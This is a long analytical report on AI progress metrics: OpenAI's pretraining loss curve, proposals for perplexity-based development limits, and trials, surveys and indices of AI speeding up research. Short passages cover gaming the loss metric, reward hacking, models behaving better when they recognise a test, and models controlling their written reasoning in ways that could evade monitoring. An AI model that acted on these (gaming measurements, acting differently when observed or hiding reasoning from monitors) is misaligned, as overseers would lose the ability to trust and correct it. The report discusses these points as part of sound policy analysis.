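Researchers have to replace benchmarks every few years, but they can give the same prediction test to every base model. OpenAI has relied on such a test for years, and in November 2026 it published its results for models since GPT-3.5. Since early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast as before, a much larger acceleration than benchmarks show. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants other developers to publish their results too, and to agree on limits based partly on this measure.

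### Perplexity and its formula

For a text of n tokens, the loss L and the perplexity are:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Perplexity = e^L

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the text's actual first token, p₂ the probability it assigned to the second, and so on. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model assigned them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, 0.77, is the loss, and the perplexity is about 2.2.

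OpenAI publishes the log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its figures of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a recent model correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. This would mean that the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the right token has risen from 37% to 47%. That seems a modest change given how much more capable a model that solves open problems in mathematics is than the first ChatGPT. The loss alone can't be used to predict how much ability a given improvement will bring.

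### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on it most today, but he concedes that it is a poor way to judge GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

GPT-4 reduced the loss from 0.99 to about 0.91, but the loss hardly changed after that. GPT-4o scored about 0.904 and o3 0.902, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was still close to GPT-4. The main exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, at 0.876. As thezvi reads the chart, steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

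Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes results after late 2025 as evidence that pretraining has not stopped working, although it was reasonable to conclude from this record at the time that it had.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits pretraining loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer pace, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

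The factor of seven depends heavily on the baseline. In the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3, the loss fell by only 0.008, or about 0.004 a year. The current pace is roughly 40 times as fast, though a small rounding error in GPT-4's score would change that ratio a great deal. But in the four months between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the loss fell by 0.08, or 0.24 a year, which is faster than today. Two release dates are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the recent pace looks extraordinary partly because the years before it were so slow.

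### Converting a fall in loss into effective compute

A fall of 0.14 in the loss has no obvious meaning, so analysts may want to convert it into effective compute. A simple scaling law for this is L = E + A/C^α, where C is effective compute and E is the irreducible loss. If the loss falls from L₁ to L₂, effective compute has grown by a factor of:

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/α)

Since E is unknown and OpenAI gives no value for α, the table uses invented values to convert a fall from 0.90 to 0.76.

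| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth in effective compute, α fixed at 0.1 | Growth in effective compute, α fitted to earlier models | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5× | 1,300× | 8 |
| 0.5 | 74× | 4,500× | 9 |
| 0.6 | 540× | 12,000× | 11 |
| 0.7 | 170,000× | 250,000× | 14 |

With α fixed, the answer ranges from 5× to 170,000×. A careful analyst would instead choose α to match past results for each assumed value of E. The third column gives the answers under this approach, assuming that a past tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss from 0.95 to 0.90. The range is narrower, but the highest answer is still nearly 200 times the lowest.

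The acceleration factor is much less sensitive to α and E. The growth rate of effective compute is the slope of the loss divided by α(L − E), so α cancels when two periods are compared. If the typical loss was 0.90 before 2026 and has been 0.80 since, the factor is 7.1 × (0.90 − E)/(0.80 − E), which ranges from 8 to 14 depending on E. Every value is above 7.1 because each further reduction in loss takes a larger proportional increase in compute. The calculation assumes that one scaling law held throughout, but a new method can change the exponent, as the MIT team found for Transformers.

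On this measure, OpenAI's pretraining has accelerated by more than the doubling in Anthropic's policy and the fivefold rate in OpenAI's own. But OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, whose losses were 0.904 and 0.902. A baseline drawn from pretraining loss would therefore count the kind of progress that OpenAI's threshold refers to as almost nothing.

### Explanations for the faster fall

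A lower loss can come from more compute, better methods or better data, so the cause of a bend in the curve cannot be determined from the curve alone. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

The forum user gw (2026) gives a more detailed explanation in *gw's Shortform* and criticizes METR for leaving it out. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model called Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It also had far more computing power than its earlier models had used, so it could quickly train larger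 ones. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for another very large training run of three or four months.

This explanation fits OpenAI's footnote and the long flat stretch. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the stored research and spare compute, whereas if AI is increasingly responsible, the fall should continue or steepen. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of AI-driven advances like the one in mathematics could conceivably come in pretraining as early as 2027. For now, the steepest acceleration measured at any company is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research, because OpenAI attributes it mainly to other causes.

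### Tokenizers, test text and contamination

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. One possible source is the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this.

Suppose the old tokenizer divides 1,000 characters of code into 300 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 273. If a new tokenizer needs only 290 tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the total stays the same but the loss per token rises to 0.94. The model would appear to have lost more than a year of progress at the 2022–2025 pace. Failing to correct for this change would hide real improvement around 2024, make the baseline too slow and exaggerate the acceleration. But it could not explain the fall since February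 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

Dividing the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes the problem. In the example, the result is 0.39 bits per character with either tokenizer. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested a similar unit, bits per byte, for comparing companies. Microsoft didn't need that unit for its own model, MAI-2, because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer and Microsoft had permission to use the same test text. MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

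Ord also objects to using code as the test. If newer models train on more code, they will predict code better without necessarily improving as much at anything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured perplexity for 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three measures were strongly correlated and predicted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index about equally well. This is some reassurance, but Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models, whose training data could have changed more sharply.

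Changes in the composition of training data also make algorithmic progress hard to measure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text is not a fair comparison between models trained on different data. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better methods improved it only 3.7-fold. If this pattern holds at the frontier, most of the efficiency gain comes from data, which is also the factor that makes losses hardest to compare.

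Contamination is a simpler risk. OpenAI keeps its test code out of the training data, but copies or close variants could still end up there. If a model had memorized 2% of the test tokens and these were of average difficulty, a loss of 0.90 would fall to 0.88, almost a year's progress at the old pace. Contamination could therefore distort the baseline, but a model would have to memorize about 16% of the test to produce the whole fall from 0.90 to 0.76. Ivanov avoided the problem by using only text written after every model's training data ended. OpenAI could do the same with new code, but it would no longer have a fixed test.

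### Progress that pretraining loss leaves out

The measure's most serious weakness is that it ignores everything after pretraining. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which begins with Claude 1 and includes recent internal models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company uses its own test text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

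IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
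| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. That rise is about a year and a half of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year for the frontier. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit that blocked models with a loss below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was stronger.

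Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss by predicting each open-weight model's score from its base model's perplexity and its release date. Between January 2025 and July 2026, scores rose 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. About half the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) therefore came without any improvement in pretraining. Ivanov infers that a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, if the same is true of closed models. The slowdown could be smaller, since companies under a cap would have a strong reason to put more of their compute and staff into post-training.

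### Proposals for a shared limit

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they have made a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit or date. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, possibly measured by perplexity. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

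A limit on pretraining loss applies to the level of the loss, not how fast it falls. It requires no baseline and no judgment about whether AI caused the progress. It also covers efficiency gains, which a limit on training compute would miss. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less.

But a limit gives companies a reason to inflate the loss. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text that contains one, however capable it is. A company could do this less noticeably by training a model to give a probability of 0.0001 to the correct token in just 1% of cases. A loss of 0.76 would then rise to about 0.84, hiding more than six months of progress at the 2026 pace. Kaplan also warns that companies can change the loss by altering the training set-up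 or the format of the test, according to the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). An auditor who chose the test text and could examine the training process would make such manipulation harder.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. When a training task rewards the wrong thing, a model can learn to raise its score at the expense of what its developers wanted. In Anthropic's automated tests, its models with larger-scale pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this result, since a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

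Pachocki's worry about monitoring survives this objection. Kaplan agrees that stronger base models can do more reasoning internally without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. In Kaplan's view, companies can still catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment, by strengthening separate monitoring models as the main models grow. Instead of a single limit on loss, Kaplan favours a combination of:

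- capability benchmarks after all training is finished
- direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring
- measurements of how much AI speeds up research
- outside auditors working inside the companies
- a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor.

The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Pachocki also asked for other measurements and named the omission of reasoning as a weakness. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assessed a simple version in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would be good but weaker than other proposals for slowing development, and that it could form part of a broader agreement. They worry about gaming but consider a number harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

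Publishing helps competitors by giving them a clearer picture of a company's position. thezvi had expected securities law to keep Anthropic from publishing until December 14, when a quiet period after its stock-market listing ends. Anthropic published ten days before that date, and Microsoft had already published, which suggests neither the desire for secrecy nor a stock-market listing rules out disclosure.

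### Loss alongside benchmark scores

Loss is most useful for showing which part of development has sped up. The flat stretch before 2026 showed that post-training was driving most of OpenAI's progress. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, yet OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch's. Post-training may have contributed less while pretraining contributed more, or the index may have missed some of the new abilities. Either way, a sevenfold acceleration in pretraining has so far produced a much smaller acceleration in measured capability, and Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate capabilities.

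The connection between loss and particular abilities is also loose. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but points out that many other things were improving too, so the lower loss may not have been the cause. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say that a low perplexity doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model can have a low loss because it correctly predicts the mistakes in a text.

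Loss does have the advantage that a company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and often months before release. Kaplan says it can help forecast how strong the base model will be. It could therefore serve as a leading indicator when a benchmark score would come too late. Companies don't need a common test for this. As thezvi points out, changes in perplexity within one family of models matter most at first, and these are enough to calculate an acceleration factor for each company.

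## Trials, surveys and work records of AI's help to researchers

Evaluators have to look at how researchers work to find out whether AI caused a fall in loss or a rise in benchmark scores, because the measurements alone cannot show the cause. If AI speeds up research, its effect on daily work should appear before it leads to a better model, so this evidence could also give an early warning. But it concerns the inputs to research, and gains in those can be much larger than the resulting gains in progress. In the hypothetical laboratory, researchers doubled their productivity while the models improved only 5% faster.

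### Controlled trials

A randomized controlled trial assigns the use of AI at random, so any large difference in results is probably due to AI. METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

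The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, which are long out of date, but the gap between the effect people believed AI had and the measured effect still matters. In a later survey, METR (2026) wrote that it knew of no other study that had both measured AI's effect on a group of people and asked the same people to estimate it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) published the results in February:

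| Trial and developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taking 18% less time means finishing about 22% more work per hour. But both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they chose.

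Some developers refused to join the study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI reduces the time to 9 hours for six of them and to 4 hours for the other four. All ten would take 70 hours with AI instead of 100, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks because doing the other four by hand would be tedious, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

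The first trial also had some of this bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The 2025 slowdown may therefore have been smaller across all the developers' work than on the tasks they submitted.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how much the selection of participants could have lowered the speedup measured in the second trial. The overall speedup was about 6%, and it rose to about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favoured high speedups. The adjustment relies on data from developers who took part, so it cannot estimate the gains of those who refused to work without AI. METR thinks these developers are the most active AI users, and they probably resemble AI company staff more than the participants do.

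Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes, because a developer may start an agent on one task and work on a second while waiting. The first task might take three hours by the clock but only twenty minutes of the developer's attention. Some developers told METR that they found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken.

METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials that assign each person to work entirely with or without AI. The second design would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the trial, but even fewer people might agree to join. The cost also rises as AI improves, because work without AI takes longer by comparison. Even a perfect trial would measure only how long people take to do their tasks. It could show, better than any other evidence here, that AI helps, but AI's effect on the rate of progress would still depend on compute and on whether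 those tasks were holding research back.

### What researchers report about themselves

Anthropic has asked its staff how much its models help them and published the answers in system cards, the safety documents it releases with new models. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the median answer was a twofold gain and the mean was more than threefold. The surveys for Opus 4.5 and its 2026 successor, Opus 4.6, each had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR.

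In samples that small, one person can change the result. If 17 people report a twofold gain and one reports a twentyfold gain, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff on Slack about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated about four times as much output as without AI, gentic.news reports. The larger sample reduces random error but not a shared tendency to overestimate. Anthropic believes the real gain was somewhat lower, according to TokenFeed. The same doubts apply to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported later in the year.

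How much an overestimate matters depends on how large a gain would double the rate of progress, and opinions on that differ widely. Anthropic put the required gain at roughly ten times what it had observed, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough.

The wording of a survey question has a large effect on the answers. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. On speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. On value, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

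In METR's sample, the median gain was 3× for speed and 1.4× to 2× for value, depending on the question. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of speed on the tasks they now do, some of which they would never have attempted without AI. If the same ratio of value to speed held at Anthropic, a fourfold gain in speed would mean a gain in value of about 1.9× to 2.7×. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's researchers do different work and have better models.

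METR's respondents were not entirely consistent. Someone who would produce half as much value in a month without AI should also need two months without it to produce what they now produce in one, yet the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

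Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Respondents also estimated, looking back, that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3× in March 2025. That month fell in the middle of the trial in which AI slowed developers down, although the trial involved different people and tasks.

Repeated surveys can still provide evidence of a trend if a company asks similar people the same question each time. If people always overstate their gains by half, a reported increase from 2× to 4× still reflects a real doubling. Anthropic's polls went from under 20 respondents to 130, so part of the increase could come from the change in who answered. METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge other people's gains more soberly than those people do.

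OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would have traded 40% of the team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with the agents get as much done as ten without them, a productivity multiplier of about 1.7. In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute. These trades make people think about what the whole team can finish, which may be why the implied gain is much smaller than in Anthropic's polls. But nobody had to go through with the trade, and some people may have assumed they could fall back on older agents.

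Another OpenAI poll closely matches the company's own definition of a threshold. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (Infobae, 2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI's High level requires a model to be as useful to every researcher as a very good mid-career engineer, relative to 2024. The sample is small and the answers are preferences, but the survey question is nearly the right one for this threshold. The poll is much less relevant to the Critical level, which concerns automated research and the speed of progress.

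### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of the company's research AI performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which has also listed the tasks involved in AI research in detail. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement.

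Anthropic's models rated the company's AI research and development from Slack messages and other internal records, and estimated that Claude led 26% of it in August, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and that none of it had reached level 5.

The jump from 1% to 26% could have come from a gradual improvement in the models, even though it looks explosive. If a lot of work was already near the top of level 3 in February, slightly better models would have moved much of it into level 4 within a few months. A similar improvement later could produce a much smaller jump, or a larger one, depending on how much work was just below the boundary.

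Models can rate far more work than people could read, but they make errors that are hard to check. A model might give too much credit to an agent that writes a long, confident report, and too little to the person who thought of the idea in an unrecorded conversation. A constant bias would affect the level of the index more than its trend. But if Anthropic changed the rating model or its instructions, the index could move even though the work had not changed.

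The total amount of work also changes. Suppose people do 100 units of research in February, and in August they do the same 100 units while agents lead 35 units of new work. The agents' share is then 26% (35 of 135). Research may be much faster if the new work consists of experiments people had wanted to run for years, but it is no faster if the new work consists of unneeded charts. Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, so the volume of extra work could be very large.

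The index is more useful for judging whether AI caused a speedup. If a company doubled its rate of progress while AI led under 1% of its research, the main cause would have to be something else. If AI led 26%, automation could plausibly have played a substantial part, which Anthropic's threshold requires.

The share of code written by AI is easier to count but harder to interpret. According to Winsome Marketing, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Redwood Research published a guess that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code that has very little value. TokenFeed reports that Anthropic also thinks the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain.

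The share also cannot exceed 100%, so after rising from 5% to 80% it can rise only 20 more points, however fast the models improve. It was a useful sign of change in 2025, but by late 2026 it had little room left to rise.

### OpenAI's records of delegated work

OpenAI records how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed. Until June 2026, agents ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where a workday is eight hours. In October, agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

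Time and money show how much the company relies on agents, but an agent-workday does not equal a day of human work. An agent can spend eight hours on a task and fail, or repeat another agent's work.

Success rates come closer to what matters. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate whether an agent completed the task a researcher gave it, and how long the task would have taken a person. The doubling of success on tasks of two to four hours between March and October, from 23% to 46%, is an average over very different kinds of work. OpenAI and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* give these rates:

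| Type of task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

Because success rates differ so much between tasks, the average depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose monitoring makes up 10% of the delegated tasks and writing inference code the other 90%. At the rates in the table, the overall success rate is 30%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and split the tasks evenly, it rises to 52%, even though the agents are no better at either task. Delegating harder work lowers the rate, so an outsider cannot tell how much of any increase in the overall rate came from better models. Giving every new model the same sample of old tasks would solve this problem,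 at least until models succeed at nearly all of them.

The classifier may also count work with a hidden flaw as a success. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. In its September report, OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

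Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This is convincing evidence that agents removed a real obstacle, though only one of many, because it doesn't depend on a classifier and researchers had no reason to stay away to make AI look good.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August. This measure is closer to research output than code or agent-hours are, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, which would allow more experiments with or without agents. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear, and says the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

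OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its newest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

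People's memories of who had an idea are unreliable, and they may be reluctant to credit a machine. Still, the answers suggest that up to late 2026 AI mostly helped test and build human ideas faster. That can matter a great deal, since a team that tests more ideas will find more good ones. One researcher had no confidence that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas for long.

### Tests of research ability

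Companies have also tested models on fixed sets of research tasks. These tests are most informative when models fail, because a model that cannot do short, well-defined research tasks is unlikely to be transforming research. Anthropic used this reasoning to conclude that earlier models had not reached its research threshold.

In one of Anthropic's internal tests, the model has to make a piece of research code run faster. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to achieve about a fourfold speedup. Winsome Marketing reports that Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup. Once a model has beaten the human result by so much, a higher score provides almost no further evidence about whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had already written in the Opus 4.5 system card that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation.

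Public tests became outdated just as quickly. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but this is a small part of their job.

Anthropic has also tried to test Claude's judgment. It took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's suggested next step with the one the human researcher had chosen. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's success rate as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The choice of moments could inflate these rates. If a session became difficult because the researcher had just made a poor decision, almost any sensible alternative would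 look better, and the result would reveal little about the many ordinary steps the researcher got right.

AI agents have done less well on harder tests from outside the companies. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) presented early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test has room to measure improvement, but so far it uses only one discovery, and a human team given the same problem might also have failed to match the published method.

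AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of agents on two whole research projects. The researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They also stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but differences in taste are unlikely to explain such basic failures.

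These results count against Anthropic's other route to the threshold, in which models replace its whole research staff. They are much weaker evidence against a doubling of the rate of progress, because in practice people can choose the research direction, notice when an agent stops too early and tell it to continue.

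## Models that link researcher productivity to the rate of progress

In a footnote to its threshold, Anthropic points out that doubling the inputs to research "does not necessarily double the rate of progress". People still have to do some tasks without AI, experiments need computers, and ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have formulas for all these effects, but the numbers to put in them are very uncertain.

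### The limit set by tasks that AI does not speed up

Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, traces AI's effect on a field to the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks. In the strictest case, a project needs a fixed amount of every task. The overall speedup S is then:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that used to go to the tasks AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes them. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work 12 times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 10 days for the unaided tasks and 90 ÷ 12 = 7.5 days for the rest. That totals 17.5 days, which is about 5.7 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 10 days, which limits the speedup to 10×.

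Extending AI's help to more tasks can therefore increase the overall speedup more than making that help faster. In this example, doubling the speed on the same tasks to 24× raises the overall speedup from 5.7× to 7.3×, while extending the twelvefold speedup to 95% of the work raises it to 7.7×. Tadepalli models these effects separately, with better technology both increasing the research produced per unit of compute and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do.

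The formula is too strict for some kinds of work, because people can change what they spend their time on. Kwa compared it with the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If researchers had spent half their time coding and the other half were a strict bottleneck, even an infinitely fast coding tool could only have doubled code output. So either the extra code has some value without a matching increase in other work, or researchers are writing a lot of code they don't need.

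### A research production function

A production function is a formula that relates output to inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a common form for AI research:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- A is the quality of the algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- F is research effort, which combines K, the compute for experiments, with L, the labour of people and AI.
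- γ is the weight of compute in research effort, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace the other. Below 1, a shortage of either input holds research back. Above 1, enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).
- λ is the return to working in parallel. If it is 1, doubling research effort doubles the immediate rate of progress. If it is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.
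- φ is the effect of past progress. If it is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases but compute stays the same, assuming that labour and compute start with equal weight (γ = 0.5).

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
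| 2× | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 12× | 1.8× | 3.0× | 3.5× | 5.0× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 6.0× | 10× | 30× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 32× | No limit | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, compute is a bottleneck. The computers are already busy, so a hundred times as much labour can only double research effort, perhaps because researchers choose better experiments. Labour can replace compute if σ is 2. Researchers might then learn as much from far fewer runs by designing each experiment more carefully and stopping failing runs early.

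The four columns hardly differ for a doubling of labour, so small gains from AI are little help in predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase. A bottleneck can also exist but set a high limit, such as 32× in the column for 0.83.

### The dispute over compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queued, so abundant labour would not bring enormous speedups.

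Training compute may also limit progress. Epoch AI notes that if new ideas, like the Transformer, help mainly at large scale, a company might need bigger training runs to benefit from them, however many ideas its AI researchers produce. But in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them, and might find other methods if compute stopped growing.

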